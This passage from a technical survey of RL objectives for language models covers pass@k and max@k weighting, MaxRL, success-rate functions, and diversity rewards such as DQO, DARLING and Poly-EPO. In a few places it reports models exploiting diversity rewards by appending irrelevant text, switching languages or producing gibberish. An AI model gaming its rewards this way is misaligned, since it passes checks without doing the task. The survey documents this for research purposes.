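| Subset average, no baseline | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Minus the best of the rest | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| MaxPO | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

With 0/1 rewards, the MaxPO weights are a multiple of the ordinary leave-one-out advantages, because all correct responses share one weight, all wrong responses share another, and the weights in each group sum to zero. In a group of four with k = 2, the update is twice the ordinary one if one response is correct, the same if two are, and zero if three are. Training for pass@k therefore keeps the relative weights of responses within a group and changes only how much each group counts.

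Training software that centres weights automatically can also produce the MaxPO direction. Centring the subset weights without a baseline multiplies the average step by (n − k)/n but doesn't change its direction. Centring them after subtracting the best of the rest does change the direction, because the average update becomes (n − k)/n times the gradient for k plus k/n times the gradient for k − 1. At n = k, only the gradient for k − 1 is left, as Tang and colleagues found.

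### Graded rewards

For graded rewards, Walder and Karkhanis sort the responses so that r₁ is the lowest reward and r_n the highest. Response i is then the best member of every set made up of itself and k − 1 lower-ranked responses, and there are C(i − 1, k − 1) such sets. Counting sets in this way gives both the estimate and the weights (for k of at least 2):

```
estimate of max@k   =  Σ_i C(i−1, k−1) r_i / C(n, k)

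weight of response i  =  [ C(i−1, k−1) r_i + Σ_(j>i) C(j−2, k−2) r_j ] / C(n, k)
```

The first term of the weight covers the sets in which i is the best member, and the sum covers those in which a higher-ranked response j is. Computing all the weights takes little longer than sorting the rewards. For four responses and k = 2:

| Reward | Pairs in which it is the best | Weight, no baseline | Minus the best of the rest | MaxPO |
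|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The estimate of max@2 is 0.68, compared with an average reward of 0.5. Here the objective does change the relative weights of responses within a group. Ordinary leave-one-out training would penalize the response with reward 0.2 three times as heavily as the one with reward 0.4, while MaxPO treats them the same.

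Graded rewards can matter more than the choice of k. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on CodeContests with ordinary GRPO. Rewarding the share of tests passed raised pass@1 from 21.1% to 25.7% and lowered pass@128 from 54.1% to 51.6%. Rewarding only code that passed every test lowered pass@1 to 9.2% and pass@128 to 22.7%.

Bagirov and colleagues also adapt the subset weights to responses from a slightly older policy. Each set then needs the product of its members' probability ratios, where small deviations from 1 compound. Eight ratios of 1.05, for example, multiply to 1.48. Computing the exact weights would require going through every set, so they replace each product with 1 plus the sum of the deviations from 1, which gives 1.40 in this example. The approximation is good only while the two policies are close.

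In deployment, the verifier that selects one of k responses may not measure the true reward. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) covers training for this case, where the objective is the true reward of the selected response. Teaching a model to imitate best-of-k with a single response is a different goal. Suppose the verifier scores a correct response 0.6 and a wrong one 0.9. The verifier selects the wrong one, so the pair's reward is 0. Without the wrong response the reward would be 1, so that response's advantage is −1. Under pass@2 its advantage would be 0. The counting formulas still work if one sorts responses by the verifier's score and adds up their true rewards.

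### Results in training

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B on MATH with 16 responses per problem and several values of k, subtracting the best of the rest. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, with standard errors between 0.5 and 0.8.

| Trained for | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 22.24 | 25.35 | 30.73 | 37.08 | 42.59 |
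| k = 2 | 21.46 | 28.61 | 32.92 | 39.59 | 45.34 |
| k = 4 | 21.25 | 27.15 | 34.93 | 41.71 | 47.05 |
| k = 8 | 20.69 | 26.78 | 33.68 | 42.62 | 48.37 |
| Method of Tang and colleagues | 19.48 | 25.41 | 31.17 | 39.34 | 44.82 |
| Entropy bonus | 20.85 | 26.05 | 32.48 | 38.21 | 43.95 |

Up to pass@8, each column is highest where the training k matches the number of attempts at test time. Training for k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised pass@16 by almost 6 points. It also lowered pass@1 by about 1.5 points because of how the objective weights prompts. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on their benchmarks.

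The method of Tang and colleagues, which trains on all 16 responses as one set, did worse than training with k = 8, even on pass@16. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to variance, because with n = k there is only one set to average over. When Zhang and colleagues fixed k at 4 and varied n, n = 4 gave the worst results and n = 32 the best. They recommend sampling at least 2k responses.

Takashiro and colleagues then tested whether negative weights help, using k = 2. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MaxPO reduced an approximate measure of gradient variance by 77.4% compared with the weights of Walder and Karkhanis. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 was 2.4% higher for that model and 5.2% higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ordinary GRPO was still competitive with very few attempts.

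Zhang and colleagues had argued the reverse, that non-negative weights make training more stable, because pushing probabilities down can make gradients explode. The direct comparison favours MaxPO, at least for k = 2 on mathematics. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to include negative weights. In its experiments on programming problems, putting more weight on successes than on failures made the model's entropy fall faster, which reduces the variety that pass@k needs. But too much weight on failures lowered pass@100 later in training.

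Decugis and colleagues also warn that comparisons with GRPO are hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues' pass@8 weights put more emphasis on hard problems, give no weight to wrong responses and shrink the whole update, and any of these effects could explain a difference in results.

Training for pass@k need not lower pass@1. When Walder and Karkhanis trained for k = 8 during the first 1,500 steps and for k = 1 after that, the model matched ordinary training on pass@1 and beat it for every larger number of attempts. On easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an abstract reasoning test that was hard for these models, ordinary training of Gemma2-9B stalled, and the model solved only 12% of the training puzzles at least once. With training for k = 8, it solved 84% of them at least once, and pass@1 on the test puzzles rose from 2% to 27%.

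## Functions of a prompt's success rate

With 0/1 rewards, pass@k is one of the pointwise objectives E_x[h(p(x))], in which h is an increasing function of the success rate. The gradient of such an objective weights each prompt by the derivative h′(p):

```
∇ E_x[ h(p(x)) ] = E_x[ h′(p(x)) ∇p(x) ]
```

The last three columns of the table give this weight at three success rates.

| Objective | h(p) | Weight h′(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
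|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass@k (numbers for k = 8) | 1 − (1 − p)^k | k(1 − p)^(k−1) | 7.5 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |
| Logarithm | log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Arcsine | 2 arcsin(√p) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10 | 2 | 3.3 |

Only the ratios between prompts matter, because the learning rate absorbs any common factor. Pass@8 practically ignores a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time, while the logarithm still gives it some weight. The arcsine weight falls until p reaches 0.5 and then rises again, so prompts that the model almost always solves count for more than those of medium difficulty. (Weights that depend on a prompt's rank among other prompts don't fit this form.)

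### What a fixed number of samples can estimate

The developer doesn't know p(x) and must estimate h or its gradient from only n responses. An unbiased estimate exists only for some functions h.

Any formula assigns a number to each possible sequence of n right and wrong responses. A sequence with c right responses has probability p^c (1 − p)^(n−c), which is a polynomial in p of degree n. The formula's average is the sum of these probabilities weighted by the assigned numbers, so it is a polynomial in p of degree at most n.

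Every polynomial in p of degree at most n also has an unbiased estimate from n samples. The n + 1 terms C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c), known as Bernstein polynomials, are linearly independent, and the polynomials of degree at most n form a space of n + 1 dimensions, so each of those polynomials is a linear combination of the terms. The coefficient of each term is the value that the estimate should take when c of the n samples succeed. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on measuring calibration, gives this proof and credits the result to Halmos's *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation* (1946), which establishes more generally when a function of a distribution has an unbiased estimate from n samples.

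Pass@k is a polynomial of degree k in p, so an unbiased estimate needs n to be at least k. The logarithm and the arcsine are not polynomials, so no fixed n allows an unbiased estimate of either. *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) also gives the lowest-variance unbiased estimate of a power of p. Applied to the failure rate 1 − p, it becomes the subset-averaging estimate of pass@k, so any estimate of pass@k with lower variance must be biased.

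The same limit applies to gradients, because each response in turn supplies a score, leaving the other n − 1 to estimate h′, whose degree is one less than that of h. These limits assume that the estimate uses only which responses were correct. They don't apply when p can be computed directly, as it can when a model answers a multiple-choice question without any reasoning.

### From a function to a set of weights

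Davis and Recht turn the argument into a recipe for training. For each response in a group of n, let s be the number of correct responses among the others. Multiply the response's score by b_s if it is correct and by a_s if it is wrong. The average update then follows the gradient of an objective with

```
h′(p) = Σ_s (b_s − a_s) C(n−1, s) p^s (1 − p)^(n−1−s),   s = 0, …, n − 1
```

Only the gap b_s − a_s affects the objective. The level of a_s is a baseline, which the developer can set to reduce variance. Leave-one-out advantages, for example, have a gap of 1 for every s, so h′ = 1.

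If h is a polynomial of degree at most n, some set of gaps reproduces h′ exactly. For other smooth functions, Davis and Recht set the gap to h′(s/(n − 1)), the derivative at the success rate of the other responses. This is biased, but for a sufficiently smooth h the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The two choices differ even for pass@3 in a group of four, where both are available:

| Correct responses among the other three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
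|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gap | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap from the observed rate | 3 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

At a success rate of 0.5, the exact gaps average 0.75, which is the correct weight for pass@3. The gaps computed from the observed rate average 1, which is a third too high. Using the observed rate does not work for the logarithm, because the gap is infinite when none of the other responses is correct.

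### The logarithm

A variable number of samples avoids the degree rule. Davis and Recht sample responses to a prompt until B of them are correct and then average the scores of those B. The average is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of log p, because

```
∇log p = ∇p / p = E_y[ ∇log π(y|x) | y is correct ]
```

This takes B/p responses on average, which is 400 for B = 4 and a success rate of 0.01. If the model never answers correctly, sampling never stops. Setting a maximum number of draws prevents this, but the degree rule then applies again. *Sequential estimation in the group testing problem* (2016) shows that a stopping rule with such a maximum produces only polynomials.

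Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, accept a fixed number of samples and work out which objective results. They start from the series

```
log p = − Σ_k (1 − p)^k / k,   k = 1, 2, 3, …

∇log p = Σ_k (1/k) ∇pass@k
```

The logarithm is thus a mixture of pass@k for every k, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Average reward is the first term. Their method, MaxRL, keeps the first N terms, which N responses are enough to estimate. It averages the scores of the correct responses and skips the prompt if there are none. At least one response is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and in that case the average score has mean ∇p/p. The prompt's weight is therefore

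```
( 1 − (1 − p)^N ) / p
```

which is the derivative of the series cut off after N terms. With 16 responses, the weight is within 3% of 1/p for success rates of 0.2 or more, but at a success rate of 0.01 it is 14.9 instead of 100. Sampling more responses brings the objective closer to the logarithm. For average reward, more responses only reduce the noise.

In practice, MaxRL subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by that mean. In a group of four with one correct response, the correct response gets an advantage of 3 and each incorrect one gets −1, compared with 1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. Because the method skips groups in which every response fails, this version keeps N − 1 terms of the series instead of N.

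The logarithm belongs to a family of objectives in *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) with weights p^(−γ). Average reward has γ = 0, the logarithm has γ = 1, and larger values favour hard prompts even more. Zheng truncates the series in the same way, so that each member has an unbiased estimate. When γ is above 1, a group with one success produces a larger update than a group with many, but that update is noisy because it rests on one response. Zheng compares the members at equal step length and finds that the best γ depends on the metric, the noise, and how easily each prompt's success rate moves, so being close to the logarithm is not an advantage in itself.

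### The objective behind GRPO

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, which weights prompts approximately as h(p) = 2 arcsin(√p) does, so a developer who uses GRPO is already using a non-linear h. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) note in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that statisticians use the same function to make the variance of an observed proportion roughly independent of p. Whether this property helps to stabilise training is an open question.

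The arcsine form is accurate only for large groups. Putting GRPO's advantages into Davis and Recht's formula gives the exact weights for small ones:

| Success rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 16 | Arcsine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.73 | 3.73 | 10.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.69 | 2.85 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.00 |

With groups of four, GRPO weights all prompts almost equally, so its objective is close to average reward. With groups of 16, it gives a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 about twice the weight of one at 0.5, while the arcsine objective would give it five times the weight of one at 0.5. If GRPO divided by the variance instead of the standard deviation, its objective for large groups would be close to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

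Developers often adjust advantages by hand, for example to favour hard prompts, a practice known as *advantage shaping*. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that if the adjustment depends only on the observed success rate p̂, then with many samples it amounts to maximising some function F(p), which they call a surrogate reward. One can also start from F and derive the advantages:

```
A_i = F′(p̂) (r_i − p̂)
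```

For example, multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1 − p̂ gives F(p) = arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)). The second term peaks at a success rate of 0.5, so it weakens the incentive to push success rates all the way to 1. In their analysis, Kimi 1.5's sampling scheme, which favours problems with low success rates, has effectively the same objective.

This recipe is biased in small groups because p̂ includes the response being scored. If F is pass@2 and each group has four responses, the average weight is proportional to 1 + 2(1 − p), so the developer is training for the sum of average reward and pass@2.

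### Whether the choice of h matters

A perfect model maximises every increasing h, so Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to plain average reward. They compare the choice to choosing between hinge and logistic loss, two standard classification losses that have the same optimum when the classes are separable.

The argument needs a model flexible enough to solve every prompt. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, studies the opposite case, in which training only moves probability between strategies that all prompts share. Suppose there are two strategies. Strategy A solves 60% of the prompts, strategy B solves the other 40%, and neither solves any of the other's prompts. If the model uses A with probability w, its success rate is w on A's prompts and 1 − w on B's. The best w now depends on h:

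| Objective | Best w | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Arcsine | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Logarithm | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.993 |
| Pass@2 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.993 |
| Pass@8 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.996 |

Liu proved that if each strategy is the only one that solves some of the prompts, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one prompt. In the example, moving w from 0.5 to 0.7 raises pass@1 from 0.50 to 0.54, leaves pass@2 at 0.75 and lowers pass@8 from 0.996 to 0.977. The paper's title is broader than the theorem, which depends on how the strategies overlap. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt and better on some, moving probability to it raises pass@1 without lowering the success rate on any prompt. In real models, strategies probably overlap a good deal.

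The choice of h affects how quickly training raises the success rate, even with a flexible model. Suppose a single prompt's success rate depends on one parameter, its log-odds. Following the gradient from a success rate of 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 8 units of training time for the logarithm and about 1,013 for average reward. A higher learning rate would make up for the slower training on one prompt, but no single learning rate suits many prompts with very different success rates.

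Tajwar and colleagues observed this difference when training a ResNet-50 image classifier, which allows an exact comparison because maximising log p is the usual supervised training. Training on average reward made no meaningful progress from the low initial success rate, even with many samples per image. MaxRL came close to supervised training as the number of samples grew. On randomly generated mazes, MaxRL with four responses per maze did better than leave-one-out training with 128 per maze.

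They also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1, and in seven of eight comparisons it improved pass@k over both GRPO and the original model. But MaxRL can be slower at first. When they trained a 360-million-parameter model repeatedly on GSM8K's grade-school problems, GRPO and leave-one-out training peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30.

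These results support using the logarithm more strongly than the statistical theory behind its name does. Sun and colleagues object that maximum likelihood's guarantees assume a fixed data distribution, but here the data come from a policy that changes during training. Davis and Recht add that log p is the likelihood of a particular answer only when there is a single correct answer.

Experiments by Decugis and colleagues suggest that no single h is best. They varied the emphasis on hard prompts while holding the peak weight fixed, with a weighting that amounts to h′(p) = (1 − p)^(α−1). Setting α = 1 gives average reward, and α = 2 gives pass@2 up to a constant. On programming problems, α = 2 improved pass@k by 5% for a 7-billion-parameter model, while α = 1 suited a 32-billion-parameter model.

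Their explanation is that the smaller model had more to learn from hard problems, and that this outweighed the noise from rare successes. By their estimate, at a success rate of 0.5, α = 3 would help only if hard problems carried at least 2.25 times as much signal as average ones. As a model improves, it also runs out of hard problems that it can sometimes solve. A schedule that lowered α as success rates rose, and later put more weight on failures, beat every fixed setting they compared.

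### Prompt interference

Emphasising hard prompts can lower pass@1. In the two-strategy example at w = 0.7, increasing w raises average reward (pass@1) at a rate of 0.2 but lowers pass@2 at the same rate. Training for pass@2 therefore reduces w, which lowers pass@1.

Barakat and colleagues give the general condition. Let J₁ be pass@1 and J_k pass@k, both averaged over prompts. Each prompt has an agreement score a(x), which is positive if improving that prompt also tends to improve pass@1 overall:

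```
a(x) = ∇p(x) · ∇J₁

∇J_k · ∇J₁ = E_x[ k(1 − p(x))^(k−1) a(x) ]
```

The two gradients conflict if the second line is negative. Without the weights, the average of a(x) is the squared length of ∇J₁, which can't be negative, so the gradients conflict only if the weights shift enough emphasis to prompts with negative scores. In the example, the score is 0.2 for A's prompts and −0.2 for B's, and the pass@2 weights are 0.6 and 1.4. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1.4 × 0.2 = −0.04.

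Low success rates alone don't cause a conflict, since raising the success rate on hard prompts may raise it on the others too. But Barakat and colleagues prove that if the prompts with clearly negative scores are all harder than the rest, a conflict occurs for every k above some threshold. They caution that the prompts don't always separate this way.

They looked for negative scores in two reasoning models, using 2,000 competition problems from MATH and gradients for the final hidden layer. They kept only problems that a model almost always or almost never solved. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this left 464 easy and 86 hard problems. The hard problems tended to have negative scores, and the pass@k weights changed the average score from +0.0028 to −0.0011. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones. Leaving out problems of medium difficulty probably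 made the conflict stronger than it would be in an ordinary batch.

A training experiment by Barakat and colleagues doesn't have this limitation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five independent runs and tested it on 500 held-out problems. The last column shows the cosine of the angle between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is negative when the gradients conflict.

| Training step | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | Cosine |
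|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.07 | 83.80 | +0.032 |
| 125 | 69.79 | 84.48 | −0.066 |
| 250 | 69.19 | 85.01 | −0.154 |
| 375 | 68.46 | 85.03 | −0.133 |
| 500 | 67.67 | 85.45 | −0.246 |

Pass@1 fell by 2.4 points while pass@8 rose by 1.65. The cosine was already negative at step 125, before most of the drop in pass@1, which fits the proposed mechanism.

MaxRL also emphasises hard prompts, yet it generally maintained or improved pass@1 in its own experiments, possibly because its weight never falls below 1. Training therefore still helps maintain success rates on prompts the model already solves, whereas pass@8 gives those prompts almost no weight. Barakat and colleagues suggest limiting the weights or training for several objectives at once, and checking beforehand whether the hard prompts in a dataset have negative agreement scores.

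## Diversity among responses to one prompt

A success rate is the same for ten copies of one correct proof as for ten different correct proofs. A request for a story or a gift idea may have no correct answer, and a user who makes it ten times probably wants ten different responses. This variety is a within-prompt objective. No fixed reward per response can express it, because it fails the mixing test. If one policy always tells one joke and a second policy always tells another, neither has any variety, but an equal mixture of the two does.

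### What the measures compare

Most diversity measures start from a similarity between two responses, sim(y, y′), which is 1 for identical responses. It usually comes from *embeddings*, vectors from a separate model that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The measures differ in how many responses they compare at once.

Average pairwise dissimilarity is the mean of 1 − sim(y, y′) over pairs, so two responses are enough to estimate it. A determinant couples the whole set. Let L be the table of similarities among k responses. If the embeddings have length one and similarity is their dot product, det L is the squared volume of the box that they span:

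```
two responses:     det L = 1 − a²

three responses:   det L = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc
```

Here a, b and c are the pairwise similarities. The term 2abc depends on all three responses jointly, so no sum over pairs can reproduce it.

The number of distinct clusters also couples the whole set. A classifier or another language model sorts responses into groups that mean the same thing or use the same strategy. If P_c is the probability that a response falls in cluster c, the expected number of clusters among k responses is

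```
Σ_c [ 1 − (1 − P_c)^k ]
```

Each term is pass@k with membership of cluster c in place of correctness.

The choice of measure can change which policy is best. Suppose answers A and C have nothing in common, and B has a similarity of 0.5 to each. Average pairwise dissimilarity is highest, at 0.5, when the model gives A and C half the time each and never gives B. Giving all three equally often scores 0.44. The determinant of the similarity matrix for three responses is 0.5 if they are A, B and C, and 0 if any two are identical. A policy that never gives B therefore scores 0, because three responses drawn from A and C must include a repeat.

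Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, saw this effect in a small test. They trained several versions of a model to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 recommendations from each. The version trained on reward alone repeated the same city. The version that used average pairwise distance as the diversity term mostly recommended two cities, and the version that used the determinant recommended the widest range.

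### A reward for being unlike the other samples

Average pairwise dissimilarity is defined on two samples, so the formula for k-sample objectives gives its first variation, up to a constant:

```
F(π) = 1 − Σ_y Σ_y′ π(y) π(y′) sim(y, y′)

f(y) = −2 Σ_y′ π(y′) sim(y, y′)
```

The reward for a response is therefore minus twice its mean similarity to the other samples. If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, this is the reward for minimising agreement.

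If three of four responses are near-duplicates, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.1 to the fourth, then each near-duplicate has a mean similarity of (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.63 to the other responses, and the fourth has a mean similarity of 0.1.

| | Each near-duplicate | The fourth response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity to the others | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Reward | −1.27 | −0.20 |
| Reward after centring | −0.27 | +0.80 |
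| Change in average dissimilarity from including it | −0.13 | +0.40 |

The last row compares the group's average dissimilarity, 0.5, with the average when one response is left out. That average is 0.63 without one of the near-duplicates and 0.1 without the fourth response. The differences are exactly half the centred rewards, so both give the same direction.

Centring shrinks the gradient of a diversity reward more than that of an ordinary reward, because each response's diversity reward depends on the other responses. With n responses, it multiplies the average gradient of a diversity reward by (n − 2)/n and that of an ordinary reward by (n − 1)/n. Centring the sum of a quality reward and a diversity reward therefore cuts the relative weight of diversity by a third in groups of four and by a seventh in groups of eight.

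### SetPO

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, apply a decreasing function g to each response's mean similarity m(y), and define diversity as the average of g(m(y)). They use g(m) = −log(1 + m), which makes a given change in similarity count for more when a response is unusual. Their first variation has two parts:

```
f(y) = g(m(y)) + E_y′[ g′(m(y′)) sim(y, y′) ] + a constant
```

One part rewards the response for being unusual, and the other penalises it for making similar responses less unusual. When g(m) = −m, the two parts are equal, which gives the factor of 2 above.

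In training, SetPO measures the diversity of the whole rollout group, measures it again without response i, and uses the difference as that response's margin instead of computing the formula above. In the example, the margins are −0.09 for each near-duplicate and +0.25 for the fourth response. SetPO adds a multiple of the margin to the usual GRPO advantage after dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. A group whose answers are all correct or all wrong therefore still produces an update, which favours unusual answers even when they are wrong.

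Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on grade-school problems with six responses per problem. Adding the margin to GRPO raised average pass@1 over six mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8%. Adding it to DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO, raised the average from 51.7% to 53.8%. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with seven responses per puzzle on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver writes an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The number of puzzles with at least two distinct correct solutions rose from 351 under GRPO to 415 with the margin.

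### Determinants of a similarity matrix

DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), the method of Chen and colleagues, adds α log det L to the sum of the rewards of k responses. Near-duplicates make the determinant almost zero and its logarithm very negative, so a single pair could dominate an update. DQO therefore replaces L with L + I, where I is the identity matrix. This keeps the log-determinant between 0 and k, but it also penalizes duplicates less.

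For each response, DQO subtracts the score of the set without it:

```
diversity bonus of i = log [ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]
```

In the four-response example, each near-duplicate gets a bonus of 0.37 and the fourth response gets 0.69. Chen and colleagues prove that the bonus lies between 0 and log(1 + k). For embeddings of length one, it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, because the ratio equals 2 minus a non-negative number. The fourth response is therefore close to the maximum, which doesn't increase for larger sets.

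They also derive an ideal distribution over whole sets, in which a set's probability is proportional to a determinant, so similar responses are less likely to appear together. A model that samples its responses independently generally can't produce this distribution, so the formula describes what the objective favours rather than what the trained model will produce.

The table shows results on GSM8K's grade-school problems, in per cent, with the share of four-word sequences that were unique among ten responses.

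| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | Unique four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.8 | 87.9 | 32 |
| GRPO with an entropy term | 77.0 | 92.6 | 38 |
| DQO | 76.3 | 91.2 | 42 |

DQO beat plain GRPO at ten attempts, but the entropy term did slightly better than both. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, DQO had the highest average reward at 5.92, compared with 5.65 for PPO and 4.71 for the entropy method, which produced the most varied wording of the three. The case for DQO is that it did reasonably well on both tasks.

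The diversity term was also easy to exploit. When the only quality reward was for a correct final answer, the model learned to give that answer and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses look different. Chen and colleagues switched to a learned reward model that scores the whole response, even for mathematics.

### Clusters of equivalent responses

Sorting equivalent responses into the same cluster keeps differences in wording from counting as diversity. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, which forms the clusters using a classifier trained on human judgements of whether two responses are equivalent. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses that fall in different clusters. If the three near-duplicates form one cluster, each has a diversity of 1/3 and the fourth response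 has a diversity of 1. DARLING multiplies a response's diversity by its quality reward, then subtracts the group mean.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with eight responses to each. The table shows the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses, and the average number of distinct responses on NoveltyBench, a diversity test.

| Training | Win rate (%) | Distinct responses |
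|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6 | 2.28 |
| DARLING with the division | 51.6 | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 |

DARLING's win rate is 6.5 points above GRPO's, but more than half of that gain comes from dropping the division by the standard deviation. Most of the gain in diversity comes from the diversity term. (NoveltyBench's own classifier learned from the same human labels as DARLING's, so that measure is close to what DARLING trains for.)

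Mathematics is a more independent test because responses are scored on correctness. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct supplied the equivalence labels for this experiment. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, DARLING beat GRPO by an average of 3.5 points on pass@1 and 7.6 points on pass@128 across four competition benchmarks. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points.

When Li and colleagues replaced the cluster-based reward with one for four-word sequences that appeared in no other response, pass@1 on mathematics fell below GRPO's. The model often earned this reward by switching languages or remarking on how hard the problem was.

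### Scoring whole sets

DARLING multiplies each response's quality by its diversity. Poly-EPO instead multiplies the average reward of a whole set of responses by the set's diversity. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) call this a polychromic objective in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*. It is their main example of *set reinforcement learning*, which scores each set as a whole and gives every response in it the same advantage, equal to the set's score minus the average score across sets.

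Hamid and colleagues tested the idea on small agents that move through grids of rooms, where two attempts count as different if they visit different rooms. Their version of PPO returns the agent to selected points in earlier attempts, makes eight new attempts from each, and groups them into sets of four. On a task that requires reaching a named object, it succeeded 80.2% of the time, compared with 73.0% for REINFORCE and 46.2% for ordinary PPO. On the hardest task, it succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 33.4% for REINFORCE and 38.8% for ordinary PPO. However, REINFORCE with a bonus for rarely tried actions was marginally better on two of the five tasks.

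Returning to earlier points is expensive for language models. Poly-EPO avoids it by building many sets from one rollout group:

1. Sample eight responses to a prompt.
2. Ask a language model to cluster them by reasoning strategy.
3. Form all 70 possible sets of four, and multiply each set's average reward by its number of clusters divided by four.
4. Subtract the average score of the 70 sets from each score.
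5. Give each response the average result of the 35 sets that contain it.

The policy sometimes learned to produce gibberish and unexplained guesses, so the clustering model puts them in a separate category that doesn't count toward diversity.

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that uses the same clustering model to add a bonus for responses in small clusters. Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20%. The untrained model outperformed both GRPO versions once it had about 32 attempts. The bonus version is the more informative baseline because it shows that access to the clusters wasn't enough to produce Poly-EPO's improvement, though its result also depends on the weight of the bonus. On two synthetic tasks with unlimited valid solutions, GRPO settled on one successful strategy, while Poly-EPO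 found more than five times as many.

### Shared or individual credit

*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) uses set reinforcement learning without measuring diversity. The model writes several attempts at a problem, then reads a set of four and writes a final answer. The set's score is the expected reward of that final answer. Four attempts that repeat one idea give the model little to combine, so training rewards variety only when it improves the final answer.

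They state that leave-one-out estimators are "strictly precluded" in set reinforcement learning, because every response in a set must receive the same signal. Orney and colleagues also call them disallowed. But SetPO, DQO and the pass@k method of Tang and colleagues all depend on them.

Subtracting s₋ᵢ, the score of the set without response y_i, from the full set's score does not change the expected gradient, because s₋ᵢ is an ordinary baseline. This holds for any set score, even one that can't be divided among the members, as long as the responses are independent samples from the current policy and s₋ᵢ does not depend on y_i in any way. A clustering model that reads all the responses together can violate the second condition if the presence of y_i changes how it groups the others.

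*SPIRAL* also gives a narrower reason for shared credit, which applies when the model combines several attempts into a new answer. The value may come from two ideas appearing together, and leaving out one attempt can't show which idea deserves the credit. Suppose a proof needs ideas A and B, each response contains one of them, and a set of three responses earns a reward of 1 if it contains both. The current policy produces A 80% of the time.

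| Credit | Average weight on A | Average weight on B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the whole set | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Minus the score without the response | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Shared credit and leave-one-out credit divide credit differently within a set, but they optimize the same objective. In a set with A, A and B, shared credit gives all three responses 1. Leave-one-out credit gives B 1 and each A 0, because removing one A still leaves the other. The average update depends only on the difference between the average credit for A and for B, which is the same under both methods.

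The recipe that *SPIRAL* takes from Poly-EPO doesn't keep the signal equal either, since each response gets the average of the sets it belongs to. With n responses and all possible sets of k, that average can be rewritten:

```
advantage of i = average score of sets with i − average score of all sets

               = (n − k)/n · ( average score of sets with i − average score of sets without i )
```

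The average over sets without y_i is a leave-one-out baseline. For pass@k and max@k, the expression in brackets is exactly the MaxPO advantage. Orney and colleagues' proof that their estimate is unbiased up to scale also uses the fact that sets without y_i contribute nothing on average. The prohibition therefore comes from how one defines set reinforcement learning, and the gradient does not require it.

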